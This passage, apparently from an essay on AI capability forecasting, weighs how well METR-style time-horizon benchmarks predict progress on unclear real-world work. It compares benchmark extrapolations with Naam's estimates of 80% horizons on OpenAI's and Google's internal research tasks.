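The objection about checkable tasks is stronger, because no coding replication with automatic scoring can test it. Agreement between automatically scored suites is good evidence that models are improving exponentially at well-specified programming tasks, but it adds little to what we know about work whose goals are unclear or whose quality only a person can judge.

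Agreement between suites on the past trend also doesn't establish how it will continue. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to the TH1.1 data, and all four fit about equally well but gave sharply different forecasts. Replications covering the same few years couldn't distinguish between these curves either, unless they were much more precise.

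Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is large. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal research tasks, after an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes on Google's. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap comes from who was timed, since Naam notes that an expert can be up to ten times faster than the general programmers METR used. The benchmark figures are also projections. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts. The growth rate also depends on the threshold. OpenAI's success rates on tasks of two to eight hours imply a 50% horizon that doubled about every five months between March and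 October. In the same fitted curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16, because success fell less steeply with task length in October. Those 80% figures are rough because they lie far below the task lengths used in the fit, but they show how one set of results can support both METR's growth rate and Naam's much slower one.
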